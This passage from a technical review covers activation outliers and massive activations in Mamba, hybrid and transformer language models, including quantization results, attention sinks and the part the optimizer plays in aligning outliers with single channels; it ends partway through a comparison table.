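Moving the weight w_t to x lets the program quantize B once for many heads. But w_t is tiny for early tokens, so w_t x_t has a few large values and many close to zero. Rounding the small values to zero does little harm because they contribute little to the state. Perplexity was 9.36 when the program quantized the weighted x and 9.35 when it quantized x without the weight.

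The paper also includes a proof that the change reduces the error, but the experiment is better evidence because the proof compares unlike quantities. It compares the error of one value for w_t x_t with the error summed over all tokens in the chunk for the alternative.

On the 2.7B model, the complete method scored 63.2% at W8A8 and 62.7% at W4A8, compared with 62.5% and 62.1% for Quamba2. With 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, the scan ran 1.47 times as fast as it did in 16 bits.

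Quantizing the state also unexpectedly kept Mamba-2 stable on long texts. The original Mamba2-2.7B's perplexity rose from 9 at 2,000 tokens to 444 at 8,000 and 3,881 at 14,000, but with SSDi8 it stayed between 8.9 and 9.5 throughout. Chen and colleagues also found that their quantized model remained stable at 8,000 tokens.

SSDi8 suggests that a few outlier channels in the state may grow uncontrollably on long texts and that quantization may limit their growth. Clipping would do this, since SSDi8 uses fixed quantization steps and cuts off any state value outside its calibrated range. In the same paper's long-text test, Quamba2, which does not quantize the scan's internal states there, reached a perplexity of 309 at 8,000 tokens. Nobody has tested the explanation by clipping the state without rounding it.

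### Which Mamba tensors released models keep at higher precision

Large models now often combine Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. *SSDi8* tested one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B-Reasoning, with only the scan in 8 bits. Average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 73.0%, and the scan took less than half the time.

Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 models also contain experts, which are alternative feed-forward networks. Only a few experts run for each token. Nvidia describes its quantized releases in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026). FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and BF16 is a 16-bit one.

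| Release | Selected experts | Mamba projections | Convolution | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Omni, 4-bit | NVFP4 | FP8 | BF16 | FP32 |
| Super, 8-bit | FP8 | FP8 | BF16 | FP16 |
| Super, 4-bit | NVFP4 | FP8 or BF16 | BF16 | FP16 |
| Ultra, 4-bit | NVFP4 | FP8 | BF16 | FP16 |
| Puzzle, 8-bit | FP8 | FP8 | BF16 | FP32 |

None of the 4-bit releases in the table stores the Mamba projections in 4 bits. For Super, a search program chose each matrix's format from its estimated sensitivity and resource use, with a limit of 4.75 bits on average. The program also kept the attention projections in FP8 or BF16, so the Mamba projections were not the only ones stored in more than 4 bits.

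According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVFP4 turned up to 40% of values at the output projection into zero in the Nano model. NVIDIA therefore trained Super with this layer in an 8-bit format, although most other linear layers used NVFP4. In an experiment on Nano, lower precision hurt training, but the experiment also changed the attention projections.

FP8 partly avoids the outlier problem that earlier studies found with 8-bit integers. Its representable values lie closer together near zero, so a large outlier reduces the precision of small values less. A model can therefore perform well in FP8 and still have outliers.

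Storing the recurrent state at lower precision caused a different problem. In an early version of Super, switching from FP32 to FP16 left accuracy on a coding test unchanged but lengthened the average answer from 21,769 to 29,812 tokens. On a second test, with answers of about 3,700 tokens, the increase was only 2%. The smaller increase on shorter answers fits the developers' explanation that rounding errors accumulate from token to token.

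Ordinary rounding can repeat the same error at every step. Suppose a state entry of 1 is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step. The next FP16 value below 1 is about 0.9995, so 0.9999 rounds back to 1 and the entry never decays. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Here it would round down about a fifth of the time. With this method the average answer was 21,392 tokens long, close to the original.

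Large values also contributed to the problem. Plain 16-bit integers did not solve it, which the developers attribute to the state's wide range, but 16-bit integers with a separate scale for each block of 128 numbers did. Super's 4-bit version, Ultra and the 4-bit Puzzle model all store the state in FP16 with stochastic rounding. The 8-bit Puzzle model uses FP32 because stochastic rounding is slower on the older chips it targets.

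These results also limit what one can conclude from Quamba2 and Q-Mamba, because their main tests used short tasks or texts of about 2,000 tokens. Errors that accumulate may become noticeable only in much longer answers.

### Does Mamba-2 have weaker outliers?

Two comparisons seem to disagree on whether quantization harms Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 more. Chen and colleagues quantized the linear layers of two 370M models to 8 bits, and perplexity rose less in Mamba-2 (from 14.16 to 17.14) than in Mamba-1 (from 14.31 to 18.95). In a late block, the largest inputs to the output projection were roughly 600 in Mamba-1 and 400 in Mamba-2, while the largest inputs to the input projection were about equal. Chiang and colleagues, however, found that Quamba loses far more accuracy on Mamba-2 than on Mamba-1.

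The results differ because the two groups quantized different parts of the model. Chen and colleagues left the scan in floating point for this comparison. Quamba quantizes the scan's inputs, and its rotation already handles the large values at the output projection. Together, the results suggest that Mamba-2 has somewhat weaker outliers at the output projection but is harder to quantize inside the scan, where heads and groups have different ranges.

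Chen and colleagues credit the normalization that Mamba-2 adds before the output projection. Dividing a token's vector by its length doesn't change the ratios between its channels, so if the channels themselves are more even in Mamba-2, the cause must be the normalization's gains or its effect on training.

Mamba-2's shared decay permits extra rotations, but these work only inside the scan, so there is little reason to expect weaker outliers. In the 8B model, channels within a head still needed their own quantization step sizes.

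Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the shared decay in models trained under matched conditions. Mamba-2 also differs from Mamba in its larger state, extra normalization and way of producing B and C, so comparisons between released models cannot isolate the decay's effect.

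## Comparison with the massive activations of transformers, 2024 to 2026

Besides outlier channels, transformers have massive activations, which are huge values at a single token and channel of the residual stream. An engineer can rescale an outlier channel in advance, but needs to give a token with a massive activation its own quantization step or higher precision. Researchers know much more about what massive activations do than about what Mamba's outlier channels do.

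### Four values in 40,000

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the residual stream at that layer. They measured the stream after each layer, not the vectors inside attention or the feed-forward network. The table shows the four largest magnitudes they found in one layer of each of three models.

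| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token, and first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

When the input is a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B's residual stream has about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The massive values appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

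Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier channels, using the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The definitions partly explain this, because an outlier channel must have large values at 6% of tokens or more, while massive activations occur at only one or two tokens per text, but a channel could still have met both criteria. Raman and colleagues make the same distinction between large values at specific tokens and large values throughout a channel.

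The vision transformer MAE ViT-L has no massive activations, but its channel 927 is large at every token. A model can therefore have an outlier channel without massive activations.

### Constant values that work as biases

Massive activations hardly change from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation by magnitude averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) in LLaMA2-7B and −1,278 (standard deviation 15) in LLaMA2-13B. The texts began with varying words rather than a special start token, so this consistency was not simply due to identical input.

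Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy is the average over five tasks, on which guessing would score about 40%.

| Treatment | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
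| Set to their average over texts | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting an equal number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. The model therefore depends on massive activations being present and large, but it does not use their small variations. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

### How a massive activation produces an attention sink

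An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Each attention head compares queries with keys, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that the head uses to average the tokens' value vectors. These weights must add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful for the head to retrieve.

Normalization connects the attention sinks to the massive activations. The four large values in LLaMA2-7B form two pairs with nearly the same ratio, 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477, which suggests that each of the two tokens holds one pair. RMSNorm divides one token's values by about 48 and the other's by about 15. Before the learned gains are applied, this brings the large values to about 55 and 33 in both tokens and shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.01 or less. The two tokens therefore enter the attention layer as almost the same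 vector and get almost the same key and value.

Attention heads can learn queries that match this fixed key. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these two tokens from layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear. The tokens' value vectors are also nearly fixed, so the tokens add almost the same vector to the attention output at every later position.

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, which gave the heads a bias that did not depend on any token. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version. But the massive activations remained when the extra key and value were fixed at zero. That variant also lets a head assign some of its attention weight without adding anything to its output, so the need to put unused attention weight somewhere cannot be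 the whole explanation.

The first token can attend only to itself, so, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains, attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This makes the first token a convenient place for a constant. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* traces the start of these activations to a single channel at the input of one feed-forward layer. If that channel's value passes a threshold, the layer's output contains massive activations.

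Sinks can also form without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the largest activation in a standard 7B transformer trained on 100 billion tokens was 3,818, and the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0%. Adding a normalization after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 but the sink ratio only to 44.7%. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that limits each channel separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. Perplexity was about the same in all three models.

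Mamba has the same kind of residual stream and normalization as transformers. Its first token also depends on no other token, because the recurrent state starts at zero and the convolution has no earlier values to use. But Mamba has no softmax, and a block can contribute almost nothing at a token by setting its gate close to zero. These differences give less reason to expect massive activations in Mamba than in transformers, though nothing in the architecture prevents them.

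### Spikes before the attention layers of hybrid models

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that combine full attention with recurrent layers. Most of their experiments used five types of linear attention, which, like Mamba, carries a fixed-size state from token to token. These models have 24 layers and either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. A 12:1 model uses full attention in one layer out of twelve, or two in total, and a 3:1 model uses it in eight.

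In a transformer, one can find massive activations by taking the largest value at each layer. In the hybrids, the largest value often moved to a different token from one layer to the next, so this method would mix up several tokens. Su and colleagues instead chose one token per text and followed it through the model:

1. For each token, they averaged the attention it received from later tokens over all heads and all full-attention layers.
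2. They selected the token with the highest average, which was usually the first.
3. At every layer, they recorded the largest absolute value in that token's residual vector, in whichever channel it occurred.

The recorded value peaked just before the full-attention layers. For each attention layer in the 12:1 models, Su and colleagues checked whether the largest value among the preceding 11 recurrent layers occurred in the last one. Over 500 texts, it did in 99.4 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 9.1% expected by chance.

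The result is less specific to sink tokens than that comparison suggests, because ordinary tokens also reached their maximum in the last layer in 41 to 94% of cases. The two kinds of token differ more clearly in the height of the peak. In the 1.3B hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, one of the five recurrent types, the sink token's value in the last layer was typically about 8 times its highest value in the earlier layers, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary tokens.

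Su and colleagues then followed a single channel through one such spike in this model. Layer 11 wrote a large value into the residual stream at one token. Layer 12's full attention concentrated on that token, and the layer then added a value of opposite sign that cancelled most of the spike. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, transformers go through a similar cycle only once, with an early block writing the large values and a late block cancelling them.

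### Plateaus between closely spaced attention layers

When attention layers are closer together, the values no longer fall back between them. Su and colleagues measured this with a retention score. For each recurrent layer between two spikes, they divided the sink token's largest value by the smaller spike and capped the result at 1, then averaged the results. The table gives the scores for the 1.3B Gated DeltaNet hybrids. The last column follows from the definition of the score.

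| Ratio | Full-attention layers | Retention (%) | Average value between spikes | Layers averaged per gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:1 | 2 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 10 |
| 6:1 | 4 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 4 |
| 3:1 | 8 | 77.8 | 304.4 | 1 |

Retention also rose with attention density in the other four hybrid types, at both model sizes. With attention in every layer, the spikes and plateaus merge into the steady massive activations of an ordinary transformer.

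The three scores are not strictly comparable, because they average over gaps of different lengths. In the 3:1 model, two recurrent layers separate neighbouring attention layers, and the next spike occurs in the second. The score therefore depends on only one layer per gap, and part of the increase may come from the shorter gap. Even so, the average of 304 means that one layer after attention, the value is large again or has never fallen.

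The same few channels hold the large values through most of the layers. In the 1.3B model at a 3:1 ratio, the largest value stayed in the same channel from one layer to the next 87% of the time.

### Moving the attention layer and adding gates

These comparisons do not establish that attention causes the spikes, so Su and colleagues also trained 340M Gated DeltaNet models with a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20. The spike always formed just before that layer, and it was weak at position 4 and largest at position 20. With attention at position 12, it was visible after 1 billion of the 10 billion training tokens. Since the models differed only in where the attention layer was, its position determines where the spike forms.

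They also tested output gates, which work much like the gate in a Mamba block. Adding gates to the full-attention layers greatly reduced the spikes and plateaus but left small ones in the same places. Removing the gates from the recurrent layers made the spikes and plateaus only moderately larger, even though it changed many more layers.

Research on transformers supports the first result. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest value in Pythia-410M was 17,536 without gated attention and 378 with it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that gates computed from the current token's residual vector almost eliminated both spikes and sinks, while gates computed only from the token's position or embedding did not eliminate the sinks.

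Mamba's gate also depends on the current token's residual vector. But the hybrid experiments suggest that gates on recurrent layers have only a modest effect, so Mamba's gate may not be enough to prevent massive activations.

### Hybrids that contain Mamba-2

Su and colleagues also examined 12 released models. Six of them, from the Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, combine Mamba-2 with attention. The table gives their results for five of these. Alignment is the share of attention layers that have the maximum just before them. The last two columns give average values between spikes.

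| Model | Alignment (%) | Retention (%) | Sink token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 75.0 | 72.5 | 245 | 21 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 100.0 | 88.4 | 413 | 78 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 97.6 | 73.0 | 343 | 131 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 100.0 | 57.0 | 98 | 17 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 100.0 | 84.6 | 308 | 74 |

The sink token has much larger values than the ordinary token in every model, so a residual stream shared by Mamba-2 and attention layers can hold large token-specific values. The evidence that these values spike just before attention layers is less consistent. In Nemotron-H-8B, the maximum occurred there in only three of four cases. In Nemotron-H-47B, values at the last layer before attention were about 1.2 times those at the earlier layers for both tokens, so the sink token's values were high across these layers but rose no more sharply than the ordinary token's.

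Zamba2's results were identical across texts, as one would expect if every text began with the same start token, because later text cannot affect the first token. This is therefore weaker evidence of constancy than the LLaMA2 result, where the first word varied.

Some values in other released hybrids are too small to count as massive under the original definition. In four Qwen3.5 models, whose attention layers have output gates, the sink token's values averaged only 14 to 24 between spikes, compared with 2 to 6 for ordinary tokens.

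### Deleting four values at each attention layer

Su and colleagues tested whether the spikes matter in six Gated DeltaNet hybrids by setting the first token's four largest values to zero at the input to every full-attention layer. This zeroed 8 values in total in a model with 12 Gated DeltaNet layers per full-attention layer, and 32 in a model with three. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%.

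The models lost between 21.9% and 63.6% of their original scores. The loss was smallest in the 1.3B model at 6:1, which fell from 63.6% to 49.6%, and largest in the 340M model at 3:1, which fell from 46.6% to 17.0%. Accuracy fell most on tasks that require finding a detail in a long text. It dropped from 36.9% to 4.3% on one that asks for a long identifier, but only from 70.1% to 66.8% on the physical-reasoning test PIQA.

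Further tests on the two 3:1 models measured average accuracy on four retrieval tasks, in percent:

| Treatment of the first token before attention | 340M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Four random other values set to zero | 29.3 | 47.1 |
| Four largest set to zero | 4.5 | 28.9 |
| Four largest set to zero, normalization divisor unchanged | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| Four largest set to the channel's average over the prompt | 21.9 | 21.9 |

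The fourth row controls for a side effect of deletion. Removing the largest values shortens the vector, so RMSNorm divides the remaining channels by a smaller number and enlarges them. Keeping the original divisor prevented this but still left a large loss, so the rescaling does not account for all of the damage.

The last row seems to contradict the LLaMA2 experiment, in which replacing massive activations with their average did no harm, because the two experiments used different averages. The LLaMA2 experiment averaged the same massive value over many texts, so the replacement was also massive. The hybrid experiment averaged over all tokens in one prompt, most of which have ordinary values in that channel. If the first of 1,000 tokens has a value of 300 and the others have a value of 1, the average is 1.3. Replacing the spike with this average removes it almost as completely as replacing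 it with zero, so the hybrid experiment does not test whether the spike works as a constant.

The random control also does not account for size. Su and colleagues looked for four other values whose removal would change the vector by a similar amount, and found none at any of the 4,096 attention inputs they checked in each model. The four largest remaining values typically had 7% of the combined size of the deleted ones in the smaller model and 17% in the larger. The experiment shows that the hybrids depend on the deleted values, but not that these values matter more than expected for their size. Pierro and Abreu's zeroing experiment in Mamba has the same limitation.

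In a separate test, Su and colleagues kept the spikes high throughout the recurrent layers between attention layers. Average accuracy across the six models and four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%. The hybrids may therefore cancel the spikes too early for the best retrieval, though the gain is small and the method requires a normal run first to obtain the values.

### What happens without any full attention

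Su and colleagues studied five model types, none of them Mamba. For the versions with only recurrent layers, they only plot the first token's largest value. Their measures of alignment and retention do not apply to these versions, because both depend on where the attention layers are.

The hybrids provide indirect evidence. In the 12:1 Gated DeltaNet model, the large values fell to less than a fifth of the spike's height over the recurrent layers, and in the training experiments the spike moved with the attention layer. This suggests that softmax attention uses the large values and that a model without it would need them less. But the evidence does not apply directly to pure Mamba, because each recurrent layer in these hybrids comes with a feed-forward network, which can also produce large values. Pure Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks.

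Research on attention sinks in Mamba complicates this argument. Although Mamba has no attention weights, one can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a later output. For inner channel i, the weight of token s in the scan output at a later token t is

w_{t,s} = Σ_n C_{t,n} exp(A_{i,n}(Δ_{s+1,i} + … + Δ_{t,i})) Δ_{s,i} B_{s,n}

These weights can be negative and do not have to add up to 1. *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models* (2024) cites work by Ali and colleagues that links Mamba to softmax without normalization.

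*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies a sink score to weights of this kind in the attention-free Falcon-Mamba-7B. The first token had the highest average score, and its score increased with depth. A model can therefore favour the first token even when no softmax forces its weights to add up to 1. The decay in the formula reduces the weights of early tokens, so the first token can keep a large weight late in a text only in channels and state entries that decay slowly.

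A sink score measures influence between tokens, not the size of residual values. Transformers can have sinks without massive activations, so the Falcon-Mamba result does not show that this model has massive activations. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies a comparable "state sink" in Mamba-2 by changing the step size Δ, and describes the sink's causal location as not unique.

### The two phenomena compared

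The table compares massive activations in transformer language models with outlier channels in Mamba models that have no attention layers.

| | Massive activations in transformers | Outlier channels in pure Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Residual stream | Inputs to linear layers, in residual and inner channels, and the recurrent state |
| Dependence on token | Only the first token, punctuation and a few common words | Unmeasured in most tensors; in Mamba2-8B, the same channels of the scan input are large at different tokens |
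| Constancy across texts | Nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 1 to 6% of the average in two models | Untested; in Mamba2-8B, the order of the scan input's channels by size stays the same |
| Effect of setting to zero | Accuracy falls to about chance | Average accuracy falls by 12.6 points in Mamba-130m and 17.5 in Mamba-2.8b |
| Effect of setting to the average | None | Untested |
| Tie to softmax | They help create attention sinks, which can also form without them | No softmax; no known link to the first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B |

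Sun and colleagues zeroed at most a few values at one layer, while Pierro and Abreu zeroed up to 1% of the channels at every token, at four places in every block. Mamba-2.8b still scored well above chance after this much larger intervention, which suggests that Mamba depends less heavily on a handful of single values than LLaMA2 does. Mamba could still depend on such values in the residual stream, because Pierro and Abreu zeroed the inputs to the linear layers, which would leave a massive activation in the stream untouched.

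Nobody appears to have searched a pure Mamba language model for massive activations as originally defined. Quamba's comparison with Llama was not such a search because it covered the outputs of scan and attention layers rather than the residual stream. Large values at particular tokens have appeared in related models, such as Jamba-1.5 and Vision Mamba, but Jamba-1.5 contains attention layers and Vision Mamba processes images.

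Searching for massive activations would require recording the residual value for every token and channel, whereas Pierro and Abreu kept only each channel's maximum. The same recordings would provide the averages for a replacement test. The average for an outlier channel should cover all tokens in many texts, while the average for a massive activation should cover only the tokens where the large value occurs, as in the LLaMA2 experiment.

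Constancy would also matter for quantization. If μ is the vector of channel averages at the input to a projection W, then

uW = (u − μ)W + μW

The last term is a fixed vector that engineers can compute in advance. Subtracting μ before rounding would remove most of an outlier channel's range without a rotation if the channel always stays close to its average, but it would help little if the channel varies widely or changes sign.

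## Optimizer or architecture: why outliers sit on single channels

The matrices that read from the residual stream can undo any rotation, so a large constant offset in the stream would work equally well along any direction. An explanation of outlier channels therefore has to account for both the size of the values and their alignment with single channels. Most proposed explanations cover only one of these, and nearly all the evidence comes from transformers.

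### Normalization and numerical precision

An early explanation was that outliers come from normalization, which multiplies each channel by its own learned gain. *BERT Busters* (2021) describes training a small BERT model with 512 channels. Its LayerNorm gains and biases moved away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. In one channel, both the gain and the bias ended up more than three standard deviations above the mean.

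But outliers also appear without separate gains, as in the single-gain transformer of Elhage and colleagues. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of normalization in models with about 130 million parameters. Outliers developed with all of them, and kurtosis was highest with a version that had no learned gains.

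Numerical precision was another suspect. Adding a small floating-point number to a large one loses digits of the small one, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in channels of their own. Elhage and colleagues tested this by building fixed random rotations into two transformers before training:

- In the shared-rotation model, every block rotated its output before adding it to the residual stream, and every block reversed the same rotation when reading.
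- In the independent-rotations model, each read and each write used a different rotation.

Both models trained as well as the original, so transformers do not need outliers on single channels to perform well. Both residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value for a Gaussian. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared once a block had reversed the rotation, so the outliers were still aligned with the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, which suggests that outliers build up when many blocks use the same coordinates.

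### Why Adam depends on the axes

These results led Elhage and colleagues to suspect Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers. For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then updates the weight by

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. Dividing by √v gives every weight its own effective learning rate, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

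Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). Adam divides each gradient by √v, which on the first step equals the gradient's size, so both weights change by the learning rate η, in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by the 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix, the gradient is (4.95, 0.71), and Adam again changes both weights by η. Rotating that step back gives (1.41η, 0), which moves only the first weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't divide by √v, so it moves along (4, 3) with or without the rotation.

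Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by ruling out other explanations, and did not claim to have proved its role. Later groups trained the same model with different optimizers. They measured kurtosis in different ways, so the last column of the table gives the value each measure would take without outliers.

| Study | Model | Adam or AdamW | Alternative | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
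| Caples and Neuhaus | 12M transformer | over 100 | about 0 (SGD with momentum) | 0 |
| Kaul and colleagues | Small GPT-2 | 140 | about 3 (SGD) | 3 |
| He and colleagues | OPT-125M | 61.4 | 5.1 (SOAP) | 1 |
| Park and colleagues | 1.4B Llama-type model | 1,818.56 | 1,575.12 (Muon) | 0 |

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, ran the cleanest of these comparisons. They trained one model with Adam and one with SGD until both had the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, did not match the loss, and their SGD model had the worst perplexity.

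Adam both averages gradients and divides by √v, whereas SGD with momentum only averages them. RMSProp divides without averaging, and the model trained with it in Kaul and colleagues' test had a kurtosis of 70, so the division is the more likely cause of the outliers.

Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient with a fixed orthogonal matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the update back. Together with a modified softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance. The modified softmax alone removed attention sinks but left the outliers, so outlier channels do not depend on sinks.

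It remains unclear how Adam's dependence on the axes leads to a few very large channels, and Caples and Neuhaus list the mechanism as an open question. In the example above, Adam spreads the step over both weights rather than concentrating it on one. In experiments by He and colleagues, a lower learning rate reduced outliers, as did a larger ε, which weakens Adam's separate scaling of each weight.

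### An offset that appears early in training

In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tracked individual channels as they trained a 1-billion-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens. They counted a channel as an outlier if its average magnitude was more than six times the average across the whole input. The number of outlier channels rose early in training, then fell somewhat and levelled off. Most were in inputs that came from the residual stream, and the released models Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B showed the same pattern.

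An ordinary channel had a roughly Gaussian distribution around zero. In the two outlier channels that Nrusimha and colleagues plotted, the values were centered far from zero rather than spread more widely around it. This supports the idea that an outlier channel acts largely as a constant offset, though they describe their examination of these channels as initial.

A shared offset also makes the vectors of different tokens more alike, which He and colleagues connect to outliers through an identity. Let X hold n tokens in its rows and d channels in its columns, scaled so that the mean square is 1. Then

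n²d · Kurt(X) + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)_ij² = Σ_{α,β} (XXᵀ)_αβ²

Kurt(X) measures how unevenly size is distributed over the d channels. It is 1 when all channels are equal and d when one channel holds everything. The right side grows as the tokens become more similar. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation above 0.8.

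But the identity does not explain why outliers align with single channels. Rotating X leaves the right side unchanged and only changes how the total on the left is split between its two terms. If every token is (1.41, 0), the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two channels. Rotating by 45 degrees turns every token into (1, 1), which has the minimum kurtosis of 1, although the tokens are exactly as similar as before. Similar tokens can therefore account for a large shared component, but something else must align it with one channel. He and colleagues found that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately, as Adam does.

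### Changing the optimizer and the architecture together

He et al. tested changes to both the optimizer and the architecture on OPT-125M. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, W8A8 quantization raised perplexity from 15.40 to 59.0. With SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates that it updates during training, perplexity rose only from 14.80 to 16.43. They also designed a block that omits the usual normalizations, shrinks each block's contribution to the residual stream and normalizes queries and keys instead. With this block, perplexity rose from 14.96 to 15.60 under AdamW and from 14.71 to 14.87 under SOAP. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and the optimizer.

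In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, which sets all singular values to 1. Rotating the coordinates by a matrix Q turns G into GQ and the update into UVᵀQ, so Muon does not favour any axis.

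They combined Muon with a single-gain normalization, an extra trained matrix after the embedding, and another before the prediction layer. Unless stated otherwise, they still trained the embeddings with Adam. The table shows models trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations, without and with a Hadamard rotation of the vectors inside the feed-forward layers. Unquantized perplexity was 11.2 to 12.3.

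| Training | Excess kurtosis | 4-bit | 4-bit, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 934.3 | 15.7 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | 361.35 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Muon, extra matrices | 703.23 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
| Muon, single gain | 66.69 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

Muon alone hardly reduced kurtosis, so Adam's treatment of the weight matrices cannot be the whole cause. Replacing the separate gains with a single gain made the largest difference, but Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. had found that this change alone does not remove outliers under Adam. Both results fit the view of He et al. that the causes interact. Park et al. did not test the single gain and the extra matrices with Adam, so their experiment does not show how much Muon contributes to the final result.

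The last column shows that rotating only the inner vectors of the feed-forward layers nearly repaired the Muon model but not the Adam model. Most of the harmful outliers in the Muon model must therefore have been on those inner channels, which each have their own nonlinear function and gate. Even a model trained with all three changes on 1 trillion tokens benefited from this rotation, which lowered its 4-bit perplexity from 45.9 to 19.3. Changing the optimizer and the normalization thus removed outliers more completely from the stream than from inside the blocks.

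The design of the feed-forward layer also seems to matter. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers are more dispersed in OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU and no gate, than in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, which use gates. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect.

### Dominant singular values

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, trace outliers to the largest singular values of the weights. They studied three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose outliers become more severe in that order. If a weight matrix has singular values σ_r with left and right singular vectors u_r and v_r, channel i of its output is

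y_i = Σ_r σ_r u_{r,i} (v_r · x)

In the fifth layer, the top singular value contributed 5% of the largest output value in CLIP, 3% in SigLIP and 93% in SigLIP2, based on the absolute sizes of the terms. The largest singular values in that layer were 3.06, 4.86 and 10.8, respectively. In the first layer of SigLIP2, even the top three singular values together contributed only 6%, so the top singular value does not explain the largest output in every layer.

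Chavan and colleagues attribute the trend to longer training with AdamW, but the three encoders also differ in other ways. Their remedy penalizes the largest singular values during fine-tuning. It raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 7% after W4A4 quantization.

Their theorem bounds the length of the output: ‖y‖ ≤ σ_max ‖x‖. The bound concerns only size, because rotating the output changes the vectors u_r but not the singular values. For a large component to fall on one channel, u_r must point mostly along that channel. Large singular values can therefore explain why an outlier is large, while the optimizer or the channelwise functions can explain why it is on a particular channel.

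Switching optimizers after pre-training has little effect on outliers. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 with Muon, large outliers remained. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports only slightly lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks after fine-tuning with Muon instead of Adam. These results are consistent with outliers forming early in pre-training.

### Two sets of predictions for Mamba

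Mamba has tensors that weights can rotate freely and others that they cannot, so the two accounts of alignment make different predictions.

| | If Adam causes the alignment | If channelwise operations cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected tensors | Residual stream and low-rank vector δ | Scan input x, scan output y and gated output g |
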